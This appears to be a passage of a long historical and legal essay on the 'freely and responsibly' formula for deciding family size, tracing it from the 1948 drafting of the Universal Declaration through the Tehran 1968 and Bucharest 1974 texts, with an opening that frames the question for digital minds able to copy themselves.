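# The right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have, and what it implies for digital minds that can copy themselves

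## The right to found a family before 1968

Since 1968, governments have affirmed in a series of human rights texts that people have a right "to decide freely and responsibly on the number and spacing of their children". This report calls that statement the formula, and calls the word "responsibly", together with an explanation that governments added in 1974, its responsibility clause. "Freely" seems to leave the choice with the parents, but "responsibly" suggests a standard that their choice could fail to meet. This raises the questions of who sets the standard and whether anyone may enforce it. In *Human Rights and Assisted Reproductive Technologies (ART)*, the philosopher Marcelo de Araujo (2020) also asks, "Responsibly towards whom?" The responsibility could be towards the children themselves, the parents' fellow citizens, or everyone who shares the world's food.

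Some hold that responsibility guides the parents' own judgement and that no state may enforce it (the voluntary reading). Others hold that a state may enforce it by law, penalty or quota (the enforceable reading). On the child-first reading, parents owe responsibility above all to the child who will be born, and it limits their right for that child's sake.

Minds that can be copied make all of this sharper. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has, or may have, interests that matter morally. It could be an AI, or it could be an upload, which is a running model of a particular human brain, made from a scan. A copy is a second running instance of a digital mind, and it starts with the memories, skills and desires of the first. A human child needs many years before she can have children of her own. A copy might be ready to copy itself within minutes, and if the first mind wanted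 many copies then presumably so will each of them. (Nobody has yet made an upload of a person, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI has interests of the relevant kind.)

The right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have grew out of the older right to found a family, whose drafters had quite different concerns.

### Article 16 and the people who drafted it

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Its Article 16 has three paragraphs. The first gives men and women "of full age" a right to marry and to found a family, "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion", and equal rights during marriage and when it ends. The second makes marriage depend on the free and full consent of both spouses. The third describes the family as "the natural and fundamental group unit of society"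 and entitles it to protection by society and the State. The article does not address how many children a family may have.

The words about race answered recent events. Rebecca Cook, in *Human Rights and Reproductive Self-Determination* (1995), traces the whole right to a reaction against Nazi bans on marriage across racial lines. The debates bear Cook out, at least for the clause on race. Mexico proposed it in the Third Committee, the General Assembly's committee for social and humanitarian questions, where every member state has a seat. According to the United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1948), the record for 6 November, Mexico's delegate pointed to notorious discrimination in marriage by the Nazis. The Soviet delegate supported the proposal with an example closer to hand: parts of the United States heavily penalised mixed marriages. (The US Supreme Court struck down the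 last such laws in 1967.)

Two days later the committee accepted Mexico's clause by 22 votes to 15, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). Britain, France and the United States voted against it. None of the opponents defended racial bars. Several argued that Article 2 of the Declaration already ruled out discrimination, and the Belgian and French delegates worried that listing three forbidden grounds might imply that discrimination on other grounds was allowed.

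The words "found a family" were added late in the drafting. In June 1947 Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the drafting committee, read its members a draft that included a right "to contract marriage" but no right to found a family. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Thirteenth Meeting of the Drafting Committee* (1947) shows that the marriage right shared an article with legal personality and access to the courts.

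In Geneva in December 1947, Charles Malik of Lebanon proposed two sentences on the family to the Commission on Human Rights, both recorded in the United Nations' *Summary Record of Thirty-Seventh Meeting* (1947). He held that society consists of groups before it consists of individuals. His first sentence described the family deriving from marriage as the natural and fundamental group unit of society. His second declared that the Creator had endowed the family with inalienable rights "antecedent to all positive law", meaning older than any law a state has made. The Soviet delegate objected that forms of family life differ across the world and that many people do not believe in God. The Commission adopted the first sentence by 9 votes to 5 and rejected the second by 9 to 6.

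If Malik had won that second vote, a government that later wanted to cap births would have faced a text placing the family's rights ahead of the government's own statutes. The word "natural" survived, and it suggests the same idea without committing anyone to it.

On 27 May 1948, in the United Nations' *Amendment to Article 13 of the Draft Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), Belgium proposed that every person should have the right to contract marriage "and to establish a family". The United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to Article 14 of the draft Declaration* (1948) shows that by the autumn the Commission's own draft had the familiar phrase "to marry and to found a family". The article changed number several times. In this version the right belongs to men and women, and the family as a group receives only protection.

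De Araujo takes the right to found a family to include having children "as a matter of course", while granting that the early texts do not spell this out. A remark by René Cassin, the French delegate, supports this reading. He told the Third Committee that the Commission had meant "full age" to be the age at which people can procreate, and that each state could fix it according to local conditions. That threshold would be strange if the right had nothing to do with procreation, although Cassin's immediate concern was child marriage.

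### What the drafters did not discuss

The historian Roman Birke traces the formula's origins in *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)* and finds that the Commission's drafters set no limit on the right to found a family and did not discuss population growth. Birke cites the United Nations' *Summary record of the 38th meeting* (1948), which covers the Drafting Committee's session on 18 May. Members debated consent, puberty, equality between spouses, divorce and whether "society" can protect anyone, but did not discuss family size. This record alone is weak evidence, since none of the wordings they considered that day included a right to found a family.

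The November debates are a better test because the delegates had the full phrase by then. They spent two meetings on the article before voting, and nobody mentioned the number of children or population growth. They did argue about other kinds of limits and about how far a state may intervene in family life.

Uruguay wanted to add the words "or any other limitation" to Mexico's clause, to cover class and political belief. Guatemala's delegate replied that this would stop states from preventing marriages for legitimate reasons, such as medical ones, and the committee rejected the addition by 22 votes to 7, with 11 abstentions. Syria's delegate regretted that the article did not require a medical examination before marriage. So the committee forbade three grounds for limiting the right and declined to forbid all others. That could support the enforceable reading, but only weakly, because the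 delegates had in mind limits on who may marry, not on what couples did afterwards.

Other votes suggest the opposite. Saudi Arabia proposed that spouses should have the rights "defined in the marriage laws of their country", arguing that the drafters had mostly considered Western standards and should respect every country's traditions equally. The Dutch delegate warned that the Saudi amendment could let a state attach unacceptable restrictions to the right to marry and found a family, and the committee rejected that part of it by 38 votes to 1. The Dutch delegate also opposed a Soviet proposal to name the State as the family's protector, fearing it would give governments "a pretext to interfere with the natural rights of the family". Britain's delegate saw a similar danger. The committee still added "by society" by 22 votes to 13 and "and the State" by 25 to 12. It then adopted the whole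 article by 37 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions.

Unlike Birke, de Araujo suggests that the silence about reproduction came from fears of overpopulation, which made it seem short-sighted to speak of a right to reproduce. Two alarming books on the subject, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, appeared in the United States in 1948. The timing is suggestive, but nothing in the debates supports this explanation, and delegates who were that worried about population could easily have said so. The records fit de Araujo's other explanation better, which is that everyone in the room assumed a family begins with a man and a woman who will have children together, so nobody saw a need to write it down.

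If that is right, the views of the 1948 drafters support neither the voluntary nor the enforceable reading. Several drafters said they distrusted state power over families, but none was thinking about a quota.

### Duties to the community

Those who later wanted to limit births found more support in Article 29, near the end of the Declaration. Under its first paragraph, everyone has "duties to the community". Its second paragraph allows any of the rights in the Declaration to be restricted, but only by law and only to secure respect for the rights of others or to meet what morality, public order and the general welfare fairly demand in a democratic society.

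The idea was in the drafts from early on, in a much more prominent place. In June 1947 an Australian delegate to the United Nations drafting committee suggested an opening passage in which a person's rights are limited only by the equal rights of others and by the duties he owes to society. The second article of the United Nations' *Draft International Declaration on Human Rights* was similar, and it justified these duties on the grounds that society enables the individual to develop "spirit, mind and body in wider freedom". Both passages are about citizenship in general and don't mention parents.

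The final version of the article does not list the duties either, and Birke observes that their meaning therefore shifted with the politics of those who invoked them. In the years after 1968, the UN leadership and agencies such as UNESCO, the organisation's educational and cultural body, read Article 29 together with Article 16. They stressed what individuals owe to others, and held that a community may limit how many children people have. Their reasoning was presumably that if rapid population growth harms the general welfare, having fewer children may be one of the duties that everyone owes.

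That argument has a gap, however, because a duty does not by itself entitle a government to punish people who neglect it. Punishment would also have to meet the demanding conditions in Article 29's second paragraph. A secret quota, or pressure by local officials without a basis in law, would clearly fail. An openly legislated limit would still have to serve one of the permitted purposes in a way that befits a democratic society, and whether it did so would be open to considerable argument.

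### Declarations, treaties and custom

The Universal Declaration is a resolution of the General Assembly, so states that voted for it made a political and moral commitment, but the vote alone gave them no duty that a court could enforce. The drafters used the freedom this gave them. When Britain's delegate objected in May 1948 that the State could protect women but society could not, the Chilean delegate answered that the committee was writing "a declaration and not a convention". The committee could therefore state the principle and leave each state to pass the necessary laws.

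Programmes and plans of action that governments adopt at international conferences are also non-binding. Cook values such documents for their symbolic and educational force, but insists that the rights in them need effective legal protection. The documents can also help lawyers interpret vague phrases in treaties.

A treaty, also called a convention or covenant, binds the states that ratify it. The first treaty to protect the right to found a family was regional, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Article 12 protects the right of men and women of marriageable age to marry and found a family, but "according to the national laws" that govern its exercise. Two years earlier, the Third Committee had rejected a very similar deference to national law by 38 votes to 1. Governments seem to have been more careful when writing a text that would bind them.

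A binding worldwide version of Article 16 took longer. In May 1953 the United Nations Commission on Human Rights had before it a proposal to put an identical article into a covenant, but the General Assembly did not adopt the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights until 1966. The marriage article became Article 23 of the Covenant. Its first paragraph repeats the description of the family as a natural and fundamental unit. The second requires states to recognise that men and women "of marriageable age" have a right to marry and found a family, and it omits the clause on race, nationality and religion because the Covenant bans discrimination elsewhere. The third requires consent, and the fourth obliges states to work towards equal "rights and responsibilities" for spouses. Those responsibilities are to each other and, after a divorce, to their children, and do not concern population.

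Unlike the European Convention, Article 23 of the Covenant does not refer to national laws. It also has no list of purposes for which a state may restrict the right, although the Covenant's articles on expression and assembly do. The duties in Article 29 of the Declaration survive only in the Covenant's preamble, which mentions the individual's duties to other people and to the community but creates no obligation by itself. The Covenant's binding text alone therefore gives the enforceable reading less support than the Declaration did.

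Each major human rights treaty also has a treaty body, a committee of independent experts that monitors it. The Human Rights Committee monitors the Covenant. It examines reports from states, hears complaints from individuals if their state has agreed to this, and publishes general comments on what particular articles mean, including one on Article 23 in 1990. Courts and governments give these comments considerable weight, but they are not legally binding.

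Customary international law can bind a state that has not ratified a relevant treaty. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Repeating a phrase at successive conferences may help show that governments hold this belief, but it is much weaker evidence that they follow the practice, especially if some of them act otherwise at home. A claim that the "freely and responsibly" formula has become custom therefore needs evidence of how states have treated parents, as well as of what their delegates have signed.

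The Covenant needed 35 ratifications and did not take effect until March 1976. When delegates met in Tehran in April 1968 to review human rights, no worldwide treaty in force protected the right to found a family. Article 16 of the Declaration recognized the right but was not legally binding. Alarm about population, which the Declaration's drafters had not foreseen, had also been growing for twenty years.

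## Tehran, 1968: how "freely and responsibly" entered human rights texts

Private organisations did much of the early work of turning that alarm into policy. According to Birke, Western governments hesitated to support birth control in poor countries because they expected the Soviet Union to use it for propaganda. American foundations, including Ford and Rockefeller, instead funded groups such as the Population Council and the International Planned Parenthood Federation. But these groups needed governments, which alone had the money and health services to bring down birth rates across whole countries. At the United Nations, Catholic and communist members regularly rejected proposals to support birth control.

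### Rockefeller's declaration

John D. Rockefeller III, who had founded the Population Council, tried to get round the problem by asking heads of state and government to sign a short text, the *Statement on Population by World Leaders*. It became known as the Declaration on Population. It opens with the danger: "unplanned population growth" threatens the world, and at current rates there would be four billion people by 1975 and nearly seven billion by 2000. (The first forecast was very close, and the second was too high by almost a billion.)

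The signatories then set out four convictions: first, that governments must treat population as a principal element of long-range planning; second, that most parents want the knowledge and means to plan their families, and that being able to decide how many children to have, and how far apart, is a basic human right; third, that lasting peace will depend considerably on how the world meets the challenge of population growth; and fourth, that the aim of family planning is "the enrichment of human life, not its restriction". The right takes up half of one sentence, and neither "freely" nor "responsibly" appears in it. PRB, in *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council*, notes that the signatories don't mention women either, although Indira Gandhi was one of them.

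The emphasis on rights came afterwards. On 18 November 1966 Rockefeller and an assistant met the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, and two of his senior officials in New York. According to Birke, they agreed that population growth was a fundamental problem for human development, and then decided to make human rights the declaration's main selling point. U Thant would present it on 10 December, the anniversary of the Universal Declaration. He wanted to end the UN's abstention on population, and a private initiative let him do so without the votes of delegates. In his press statement he asked for the right of parents to determine the number of their children to have "a place of importance at this moment in man's history". He also argued that in many cases the world could not solve its food shortage without moderating population growth.

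The first release had only 12 signatures. In 1967 Claxton, who handled population matters at the US State Department, explained why to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in *Action Memorandum From the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State*. Rusk had thought that President Johnson should wait until another major developed country was ready to sign, so that he would not be the only such leader on the list. Japan's prime minister had said he would sign, but declined once he learned that Johnson would not. Claxton now urged Johnson to sign, calling the text "fundamentally right, sound and conservatively worded".

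Johnson agreed and wanted more leaders to join him. Claxton, in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State*, divided the work between Rockefeller, who would write to the leaders again, and American ambassadors, who would tell several of them that the President would welcome their joining him. By Human Rights Day in December 1967, 30 leaders had signed, according to the Population Council's *World leaders declaration on population* (1967). Birke puts their countries' share of the world's population at 39 per cent. Morocco's foreign minister had told Rockefeller that King Hassan II strongly wished to see the idea written into the Universal Declaration.

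In the meantime the General Assembly had adopted its own text, resolution 2211. The committee's report on it, the UN General Assembly's *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1966), shows that Iraq introduced the draft for a group of sponsors that included India, Sweden, Yugoslavia and the United States. Most of the resolution concerns studies, training and coordination between UN agencies. The part people later cited is in the preamble, where the Assembly recognised that nations are sovereign over their population policies, "with due regard to the principle" that family size "should be the free choice of each individual family". A government could give that principle due regard and still override it. The resolution leaves policy to states and family size to families, with no way to decide between them if the two conflict. That may be why it was so easy to accept. A United Nations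 table of that session's resolutions lists it as adopted without a vote on 17 December 1966.

"Freely" therefore had a forerunner in "free choice". The closest precedent for "responsibly" is in a 1967 papal encyclical, which Claxton quoted to Rusk as a sign that Catholic opposition was softening. Pope Paul VI wrote that parents decide how many children to have, taking into account their responsibilities towards God, themselves, the children they already have, and the community. It is unclear whether the sponsors at Tehran had this passage in mind, but it shows that someone could already speak of responsibility to the community and still leave the decision to the parents.

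### The vote on Resolution XVIII

The International Conference on Human Rights met in Tehran from 22 April to 13 May 1968, with 84 states represented. Delegates spent most of their time on apartheid, colonialism and the Middle East, but U Thant tried to keep some attention on population. In his opening address, reprinted in the United Nations' *Final Act of the International Conference on Human Rights* (1968), he reminded delegates that the thirty leaders believed in a right to decide the number and spacing of children. He had also commissioned a study of family planning and human rights from the French demographer Alfred Sauvy.

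On 29 April, after Sweden's delegate had described family planning as a woman's right, Cuba's delegate, Carlos Alfaras, asked how anyone could speak of the rights of children and the family when imperialism had embraced the theory of a "population explosion". He said that the imperialists wished to end poverty "by eliminating the poor", and that nobody knew enough to set a limit on how many people the earth could support. No other delegate answered him. In the next day or so, the Belgian and Pakistani delegates and an official of the UN's food agency all described population growth as a danger.

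On 1 May ten countries put a draft resolution to the conference's Second Committee: Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Morocco, Tunisia, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Chile. Many of these sponsors were developing countries, so it is hard to regard the resolution as simply imposed by the West. India had included measures to slow population growth in its first five-year plan, in 1951, and several other governments saw high birth rates as an obstacle to modernisation.

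The committee adopted the draft after little debate by 49 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions, and kept no record of who abstained. When the draft came before the full conference on 12 May, only Petr Nedbailo of Ukraine spoke against it. (Ukraine was part of the Soviet Union but had its own seat at the UN.) His delegation rejected the idea that growing populations had "a decisive influence" on whether people could exercise their rights. Like Alfaras, he disputed the draft's account of the problem but did not deny that people may decide how many children to have.

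### Two texts, two settings

Resolution XVIII, "Human rights aspects of family planning", has four operative paragraphs, and the right to decide appears only in the third, after two about population growth. In the first, the conference observes that rapid population growth in some areas hampers the struggle against hunger and poverty and makes it harder to provide things such as food, housing, medical care and education, which impairs "the full realization of human rights". In the second, it recognises that slower growth in those areas would improve people's opportunities to enjoy their rights. In the third, it declares that couples have a basic human right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart, and a right to adequate education and information on the subject. In the fourth, it urges governments and UN bodies to pay close attention to what population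 growth implies for human rights.

The third paragraph does not follow from the first two. If large families are impairing everyone's rights, a right to choose a large family looks like part of the problem. The Declaration on Population supplies the missing assumption, which is that most parents want to plan their families and lack only the knowledge and the means. If parents who can choose will mostly choose fewer children, free choice serves both the individual's rights and the planner's aims. If the assumption failed in a given country, a planner would have to rely on the word "responsibly", and the sponsors did not explain what would happen then.

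Someone who favours the enforceable reading can therefore point to the first two paragraphs and infer that the responsibility is to the community, whose rights are at stake. But the strongest request to governments in the operative paragraphs is for attention. Those paragraphs contain no limit on births and no penalty, and the preamble repeats the principle of free choice from resolution 2211.

The Proclamation of Tehran is a separate text, which the conference adopted by consensus a day later, on 13 May. Paragraph 16 first says that protecting families and children is still a matter for the international community, then gives parents a basic human right to determine "freely and responsibly" how many children they have and at what intervals. It includes no right to education and information, and it says "parents" where the resolution says "couples". Neither word covers a single person deciding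 alone. Taken literally, "parents" would also exclude a couple who have no children yet, though nobody seems to have intended that.

The two texts differ much more in context than in wording. None of the Proclamation's nineteen paragraphs mentions population growth. Paragraph 15 condemns discrimination against women, and paragraph 17 is about the young. Someone who read only the Proclamation would probably take "responsibly" to mean responsibly towards one's children, since the preceding sentence is about protecting them, while the resolution would make a reader think first of food supplies and housing. The Proclamation therefore gives the child-first reading some support, though only from context. People often quote the two texts as one, which hides this difference in context, the best evidence for what "responsibly" could have meant at the time.

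### What the delegates meant by it

Six months later, some of the same governments were drafting a declaration on social development in the General Assembly's Third Committee. An article on the family ended with the words "each family having the right to decide the number of its children". France wanted to delete those words. Helvi Sipilä of Finland proposed replacing them with the Tehran wording, and the UN General Assembly's *Third Committee, 1599th Meeting* (1968) records her reasons. She wanted "parents" instead of "family" because the parents should decide, not the whole family. She wanted "freely" to emphasize that the decision was the parents' alone, and "responsibly" to remind them to have "due regard to the well-being of the entire family".

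This is the closest thing to an official explanation of the word by one of the resolution's sponsors, and it favours the voluntary reading, because it describes a reminder rather than a limit and refers to the well-being of the family's own members. Sipilä's account should be discounted somewhat, because she was trying to win votes, and in the same speech she called the population explosion one of the world's most serious problems and said that the well-being of the whole community ultimately depended on what couples decided. Even so, it is better evidence than the explanation offered by C-Fam, the Center for Family and Human Rights, a group that opposes the UN's reproductive rights agenda. C-Fam's *What does a right to family planning mean?* attributes "responsibly" to rising concern about population growth, which made the word "a necessary counterpoint" to "freely". Such concern certainly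 lay behind the resolution, but that does not show that the delegates who voted for the word understood it as a limit.

Some delegates clearly did want the text to help slow population growth. Pakistan's delegate supported Sipilä's wording because population growth threatened to cancel out any progress that developing countries made. Tunisia's delegate wanted to add that parents would decide "within the framework of national objectives", which Finland did not accept. Chile had sponsored the resolution in Tehran, but its delegate now wanted to remove the phrase on family size altogether. He argued that nobody disputed the right, but that people might read the text as requiring parents to limit the number of their children, which would violate their rights. Guinea's delegate objected that some countries needed more people, and France's had argued earlier that the right could not be universal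 when parts of the world were underpopulated.

### "Exclusive"

The next day Spain's delegate proposed to speak of the "exclusive" right of parents. According to the UN General Assembly's *Third Committee, 1600th Meeting* (1968), he argued that the family needed protection from interference by development planners. Argentina's delegate supported him, complaining that certain international agencies sometimes seemed to want to impose policies of limiting births on developing countries. The delegate added that Argentina, which was underpopulated, could never accept this. Guatemala, Brazil and Uganda also supported an exclusive right.

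Mauritania's delegate asked for the word to be removed, arguing that in developing countries the parents' right was tied to "the requirements of national development". Guinea and Tunisia supported her. France, which had by then taken over drafting a compromise, gave way and removed the word.

The word reappeared in December 1969, when the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Social Progress and Development. Article 4 gives parents "the exclusive right to determine freely and responsibly" how many children they have and how far apart.

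"Freely" means that parents should decide without pressure, and a state might claim to respect that while keeping a say in the outcome. "Exclusive" rules this out by leaving the decision to the parents alone. "Responsibly" can still describe what they should consider, but a quota would put someone else in charge of the number. Of all the early versions of the formula, the one with "exclusive" is the hardest to reconcile with the enforceable reading. The point is stronger given the November debate, in which the governments that opposed the word did so precisely because it would separate family size from national planning.

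However, Article 22 of the same Declaration calls for population programmes "within the framework of national demographic policies", which is close to what Tunisia had asked for. These programmes should give families the knowledge and means to exercise their right, which the article does not call "exclusive". The mention of means was also new, since Resolution XVIII had in effect promised information about contraception but not contraceptives. Later versions of the formula kept the means and dropped "exclusive".

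### Did Tehran create a right?

*Fifty years ago, it became official* (2018), from the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), says that in Tehran "the world declared family planning to be a basic human right", making it an obligation of every country, government and policymaker. In more measured terms, UNFPA's *International Conference on Human Rights* describes the Proclamation as the first global agreement to affirm the right of parents to determine the number and spacing of their children.

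That second, narrower claim is well supported. Momtaz, a former chairman of the International Law Commission, also calls paragraph 16 "unquestionably a first" in the legal commentary *Proclamation of Teheran* (2009), and notes that the General Assembly endorsed the Proclamation in December 1968. The claim about obligations is much weaker. The Proclamation and the resolution were non-binding, and governments knew it. In November 1968 Peru's delegate dismissed the Tehran texts as "in no way mandatory" and added that some of the experts there had been expressing personal ideas. When Finland asked for the new article to use the word "recognizing" for the parents' right, France's delegate refused because the verb would imply that states should write the right into their laws. He said that a number of countries were not prepared to do that and could only be asked to respect the right.

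UNFPA also overstates what the right covers. The right is to decide on the number and spacing of one's children, and Sipilä deliberately avoided "family planning" because people interpreted the phrase differently. Momtaz goes further and finds in paragraph 16 an implicit right to terminate a pregnancy. Nothing in the Proclamation's wording supports this, and Belgium's delegate, who favoured the Tehran formula in November, thought it could not be interpreted as legalising abortion.

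Birke focuses more on the purpose of the right than on whether it exists, and argues that rights language served a programme whose overriding aim was to lower birth rates. The November 1966 meeting, the order of the paragraphs in Resolution XVIII and what the United States did next are strong evidence for this. The State Department suggested that its embassies cite the new right when urging governments to adopt population measures. A 1974 National Security Council study advised that "repeatedly asserting" the right of couples to decide would help to minimise accusations of imperialism.

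Population campaigners had worked to bring about the Tehran wording, but Argentina and Spain tried to use it to block population campaigns. In Ireland, where overpopulation was not a concern and selling contraceptives was illegal until 1980, activists cited Resolution XVIII to the prime minister as proof that the ban violated human rights. Yugoslavia put the formula into its constitution in 1974. Vida Tomšič, who led the country's family planning council, argued that under socialism the right could not conflict with population policy, because the people and the state wanted the same thing. Birke's own history includes the Irish and Yugoslav cases, which suggest that the campaigners soon lost control of how the wording was used.

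C-Fam accepts much the same story about motives but draws a more radical conclusion. It argues that nations did not establish a right at Tehran but "simply used rights language to endorse a contemporary foreign aid agenda". In its view, fundamental rights exist before any political order, and governments merely recognised them in 1948. It places family planning in social policy, like a standard of health. C-Fam concedes that a couple's right to plan the number and spacing of their children might be "found" within other rights, such as bodily integrity.

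That concession weakens C-Fam's argument. If no conference can create a fundamental right, then Tehran did not create this one, but neither did the Universal Declaration create the right to marry. On C-Fam's own view, the question is whether the governments recognised a right that already existed. Their motives cannot settle that, just as Mexico's wish to condemn the Nazis did not settle whether people of different races had a right to marry. C-Fam has a stronger argument when it doubts that couples have a right to contraceptives, or to foreign aid to pay for them, because supplying couples depends on a budget and leaving them to decide does not.

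Lawyers who believe the right is binding have usually relied on more than Tehran. *Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies*, a 1995 law journal note, argues that reproductive choice has become part of customary international law, and it cites treaties and national laws as well as non-binding resolutions. On that view, Tehran is an early piece of evidence among many that accumulated over decades.

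So UNFPA is right that governments announced something new in 1968, Birke is right about why, and C-Fam is right that the announcement did not bind anyone. The disagreement over "responsibly" is harder to resolve because the conference never defined the word. The essayist Jonathan Lieberson, whom C-Fam quotes, thought the formula "can mean well nigh what one wishes it to mean". In his view, it might justify a couple who choose to have twelve children, or allow them only as many as suit a socially desirable population size. In December 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin attacked the idea of leaving the choice to families. Governments first said what the responsibility consisted of when they met in Bucharest in 1974.

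## Bucharest, 1974: what the responsibility was said to consist of

Governments at the World Population Conference, held in Bucharest from 19 to 30 August 1974, had very different ideas of the problem. The United States led the countries that saw population growth as a threat to prosperity, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. *Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies* notes that developing countries blamed the degradation of the earth on the rich world's industry and heavy consumption, not on the number of people in poor countries. On its last day, the conference adopted the World Population Plan of Action, which mostly reflects the second view. It puts "socio-economic transformation" ahead of population policy and recommends no world norm for family size.

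Carl Wahren, a political scientist, chaired the informal negotiations at the request of developing countries. He recalls that a drafting group of up to 90 people began with opposing views on almost every major issue and reached a "remarkable consensus", including on the balance between rights and responsibilities. Wahren, who also served as secretary-general of the International Planned Parenthood Federation, now argues that the world has forgotten the responsibility half of that balance, so he has a reason to remember the agreement as firmer than it was.

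Some delegates were much less enthusiastic at the time. Pakistan's delegate said that the group had adopted most of its amendments "under the stress of physical fatigue and pressure of time", according to the conference report (United Nations, 1975). Japan's delegate regretted that the changes had obscured an earlier warning about rapid population growth. The conference adopted the Plan by consensus, without a final vote, although Wahren remembers that only the Vatican abstained. The Holy See announced that it could not take part in the consensus, citing its concerns about the family, respect for life and birth prevention.

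### The sentence and the votes on it

Under paragraph 14(f) of the Plan, all couples and individuals "have the basic right to decide freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart, and a right to the information, education and means to do so. Governments had not explained this responsibility in Tehran, but in the Plan they wrote that the responsibility of couples and individuals "takes into account the needs of their living and future children", as well as the responsibilities they have towards the community.

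The Tehran texts had given the right only to "couples" or "parents". Adding individuals extends it to single women, for example, and suggests that a wife has the right herself, not just jointly with her husband. The paragraph does not settle what happens if the two disagree.

The working group only narrowly kept the word "individuals". According to the UN record, the draft already said "individuals" and the group was choosing a replacement, so the vote was closer to adding "couples" than to adding "individuals". Forty-eight delegations preferred "couples and individuals", 41 preferred "couples", and 6 abstained. The chairman treated this as a test of preference and declared the longer wording adopted.

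The vote on the responsibility clause was not close at all. Brazil proposed to delete the whole explanation, and the group rejected this by 70 votes to 7, with 10 abstentions. Brazil had supported an "exclusive" right of parents in 1968, so it may have feared that the explanation would give population planners an opening. If Brazil had won, the right would look much as it does in the list of key principles in UNFPA's *World Conference on Population*, where people decide "freely and responsibly" and there is no account of what the second word involves. (UNFPA quotes the full sentence further down the page.)

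### Living children, future children and the community

Living children are the simplest case because they already exist and parents can see what they need. In the conference's committee on the family, delegates widely acknowledged that the number and spacing of births affect the health of mothers and children, as well as each child's chances of developing fully. At the World Food Conference later that year, according to the United Nations record of its resolutions, governments noted a link between malnutrition and pregnancies that come too close together. They called for women to have the means to space their children so that they could breastfeed for as long as possible. A mother with a young baby might therefore wait before having another, and parents who can barely feed three children might stop there. Those parents could decide this without any opinion about the size of the world's population,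 and a richer couple could reasonably decide differently.

The word "their" limits "future children" to the couple's own, so the phrase does not cover future generations in general. These children are harder to think about because a child who has not been conceived has no needs yet, and never will if her parents decide against having her. The most sensible interpretation is that before having a child, people should consider whether they could meet the needs she would have, and how having her now would affect any children they have later. Wahren describes an ideal of this kind among the founders of the family planning movement, including his mentor Elise Ottesen-Jensen. They hoped that every child would be born with a reasonable chance of good nutrition, clothing, schooling, housing and eventually a job.

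The Plan contains no standard for how good a child's prospects must be. If the standard were high, very poor people would act irresponsibly by having any children at all. The Plan does recognise that states should prepare "the social and economic conditions" in which all couples can have the number of children they want. So if a couple cannot afford to raise a child, the government may be partly at fault.

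Parents are to consider the *needs* of their children but their *responsibilities* towards the community, and the paragraph does not list those responsibilities. The explanation is circular here, because it says that acting responsibly involves taking account of one's responsibilities. It is also unclear whether "the community" is a village, a nation or everyone on earth. Their interests could conflict, since a village might need more farm workers while the country is short of food.

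A responsibility to the community doesn't always favour smaller families, either. The Plan advises countries that want faster population growth to reduce mortality first and, where appropriate, to encourage higher fertility and immigration. In such a country, the responsible choice could be to have a fourth child. A government can define responsibility to the community as whatever its demographers currently recommend, which is harder to do with responsibility for the needs of a particular child.

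### What the paragraph leaves out

Paragraph 14(f) does not rank the interests of a couple's children against the community's. These can conflict, for example, when an only daughter would benefit from a sibling but her country is trying to reduce its birth rate. The committee on the family came closer to a ranking. It affirmed the sovereign right of governments to set population policy, the right of couples and individuals to decide, and the right of children to develop in relative health and well-being. Many of its members thought any conflict between these rights should be resolved "in favour of the individual".

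That is useful evidence against quotas, but it comes from a summary of what many delegates thought, not from the Plan. It also doesn't help with conflicts between a parent and a child, since both are individuals.

The paragraph doesn't name anyone to judge whether a couple has decided responsibly, either. Grammatically, the couples and individuals do the considering, and considering the community is different from obeying it, so a couple could think carefully about the community and still have a fifth child. The verb is "takes into account", with no "must" or "shall". An official who wanted to overrule the couple would have to argue that they had not really considered the community, or that nobody who had considered it properly could have made that choice.

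The paragraph contains no penalty, although the Plan as a whole allows governments to apply some pressure. They may adopt "incentive and disincentive schemes" to influence family size, so long as these do not violate human rights. They should not, in principle, cut family allowances or maternity benefits to lower the birth rate. *Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies* argues that "freely" rules out incentives and disincentives as well as overt coercion. Whether or not that is a sound reading of later law, governments were not willing to go that far in 1974.

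Governments had agreed on what a responsible person thinks about but left open what she should conclude, so Jonathan Lieberson's complaint about the formula still applies to the longer sentence. He objected that it could fit both a couple who choose to have twelve children and a maximum set by society. The couple may have considered all three matters and concluded that they could provide for everyone, while a planner can cite the community to justify a maximum of two.

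### The question in Amsterdam and three answers to it

Experts had discussed these questions seven months earlier, at a UN Symposium on Population and Human Rights in Amsterdam from 21 to 29 January 1974. It was the last of four symposia, after others on development, the family, and resources and the environment. The experts' 61-page report, *World Population Conference, 1974* (1974) from CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America, went to Latin American governments at a preparatory meeting in April. According to CEPAL, the conference's basic documents took account of the symposia's conclusions as far as possible, and the delegates who drafted the Plan had the Amsterdam report before them.

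None of this settled whether a community may limit births. The Bucharest text can be interpreted to fit three different answers.

On the voluntary reading, the state may not limit how many children people have, although it may teach them about the effects of large families and supply contraceptives. The strongest support is paragraph 29, in which governments recommended that all countries respect and ensure the right "regardless of their over-all demographic goals". They also recommended there that countries seek to preserve variation in family size even where low fertility is a policy objective, which is very difficult under a uniform quota.

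Two of the conference's resolutions support the same reading. Mexico's called for family planning programmes in which "no coercive measures are used". Algeria's originally said that couples and individuals should have "full freedom to choose the size of their family". After informal consultations, its delegate added that they should choose "in a responsible manner", but kept the requirement that states respect their decisions. The conference adopted both resolutions without a vote.

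The voluntary reading may leave the community's claim with no practical effect. If most couples consider the community and then have large families anyway, the government can only keep trying to persuade them.

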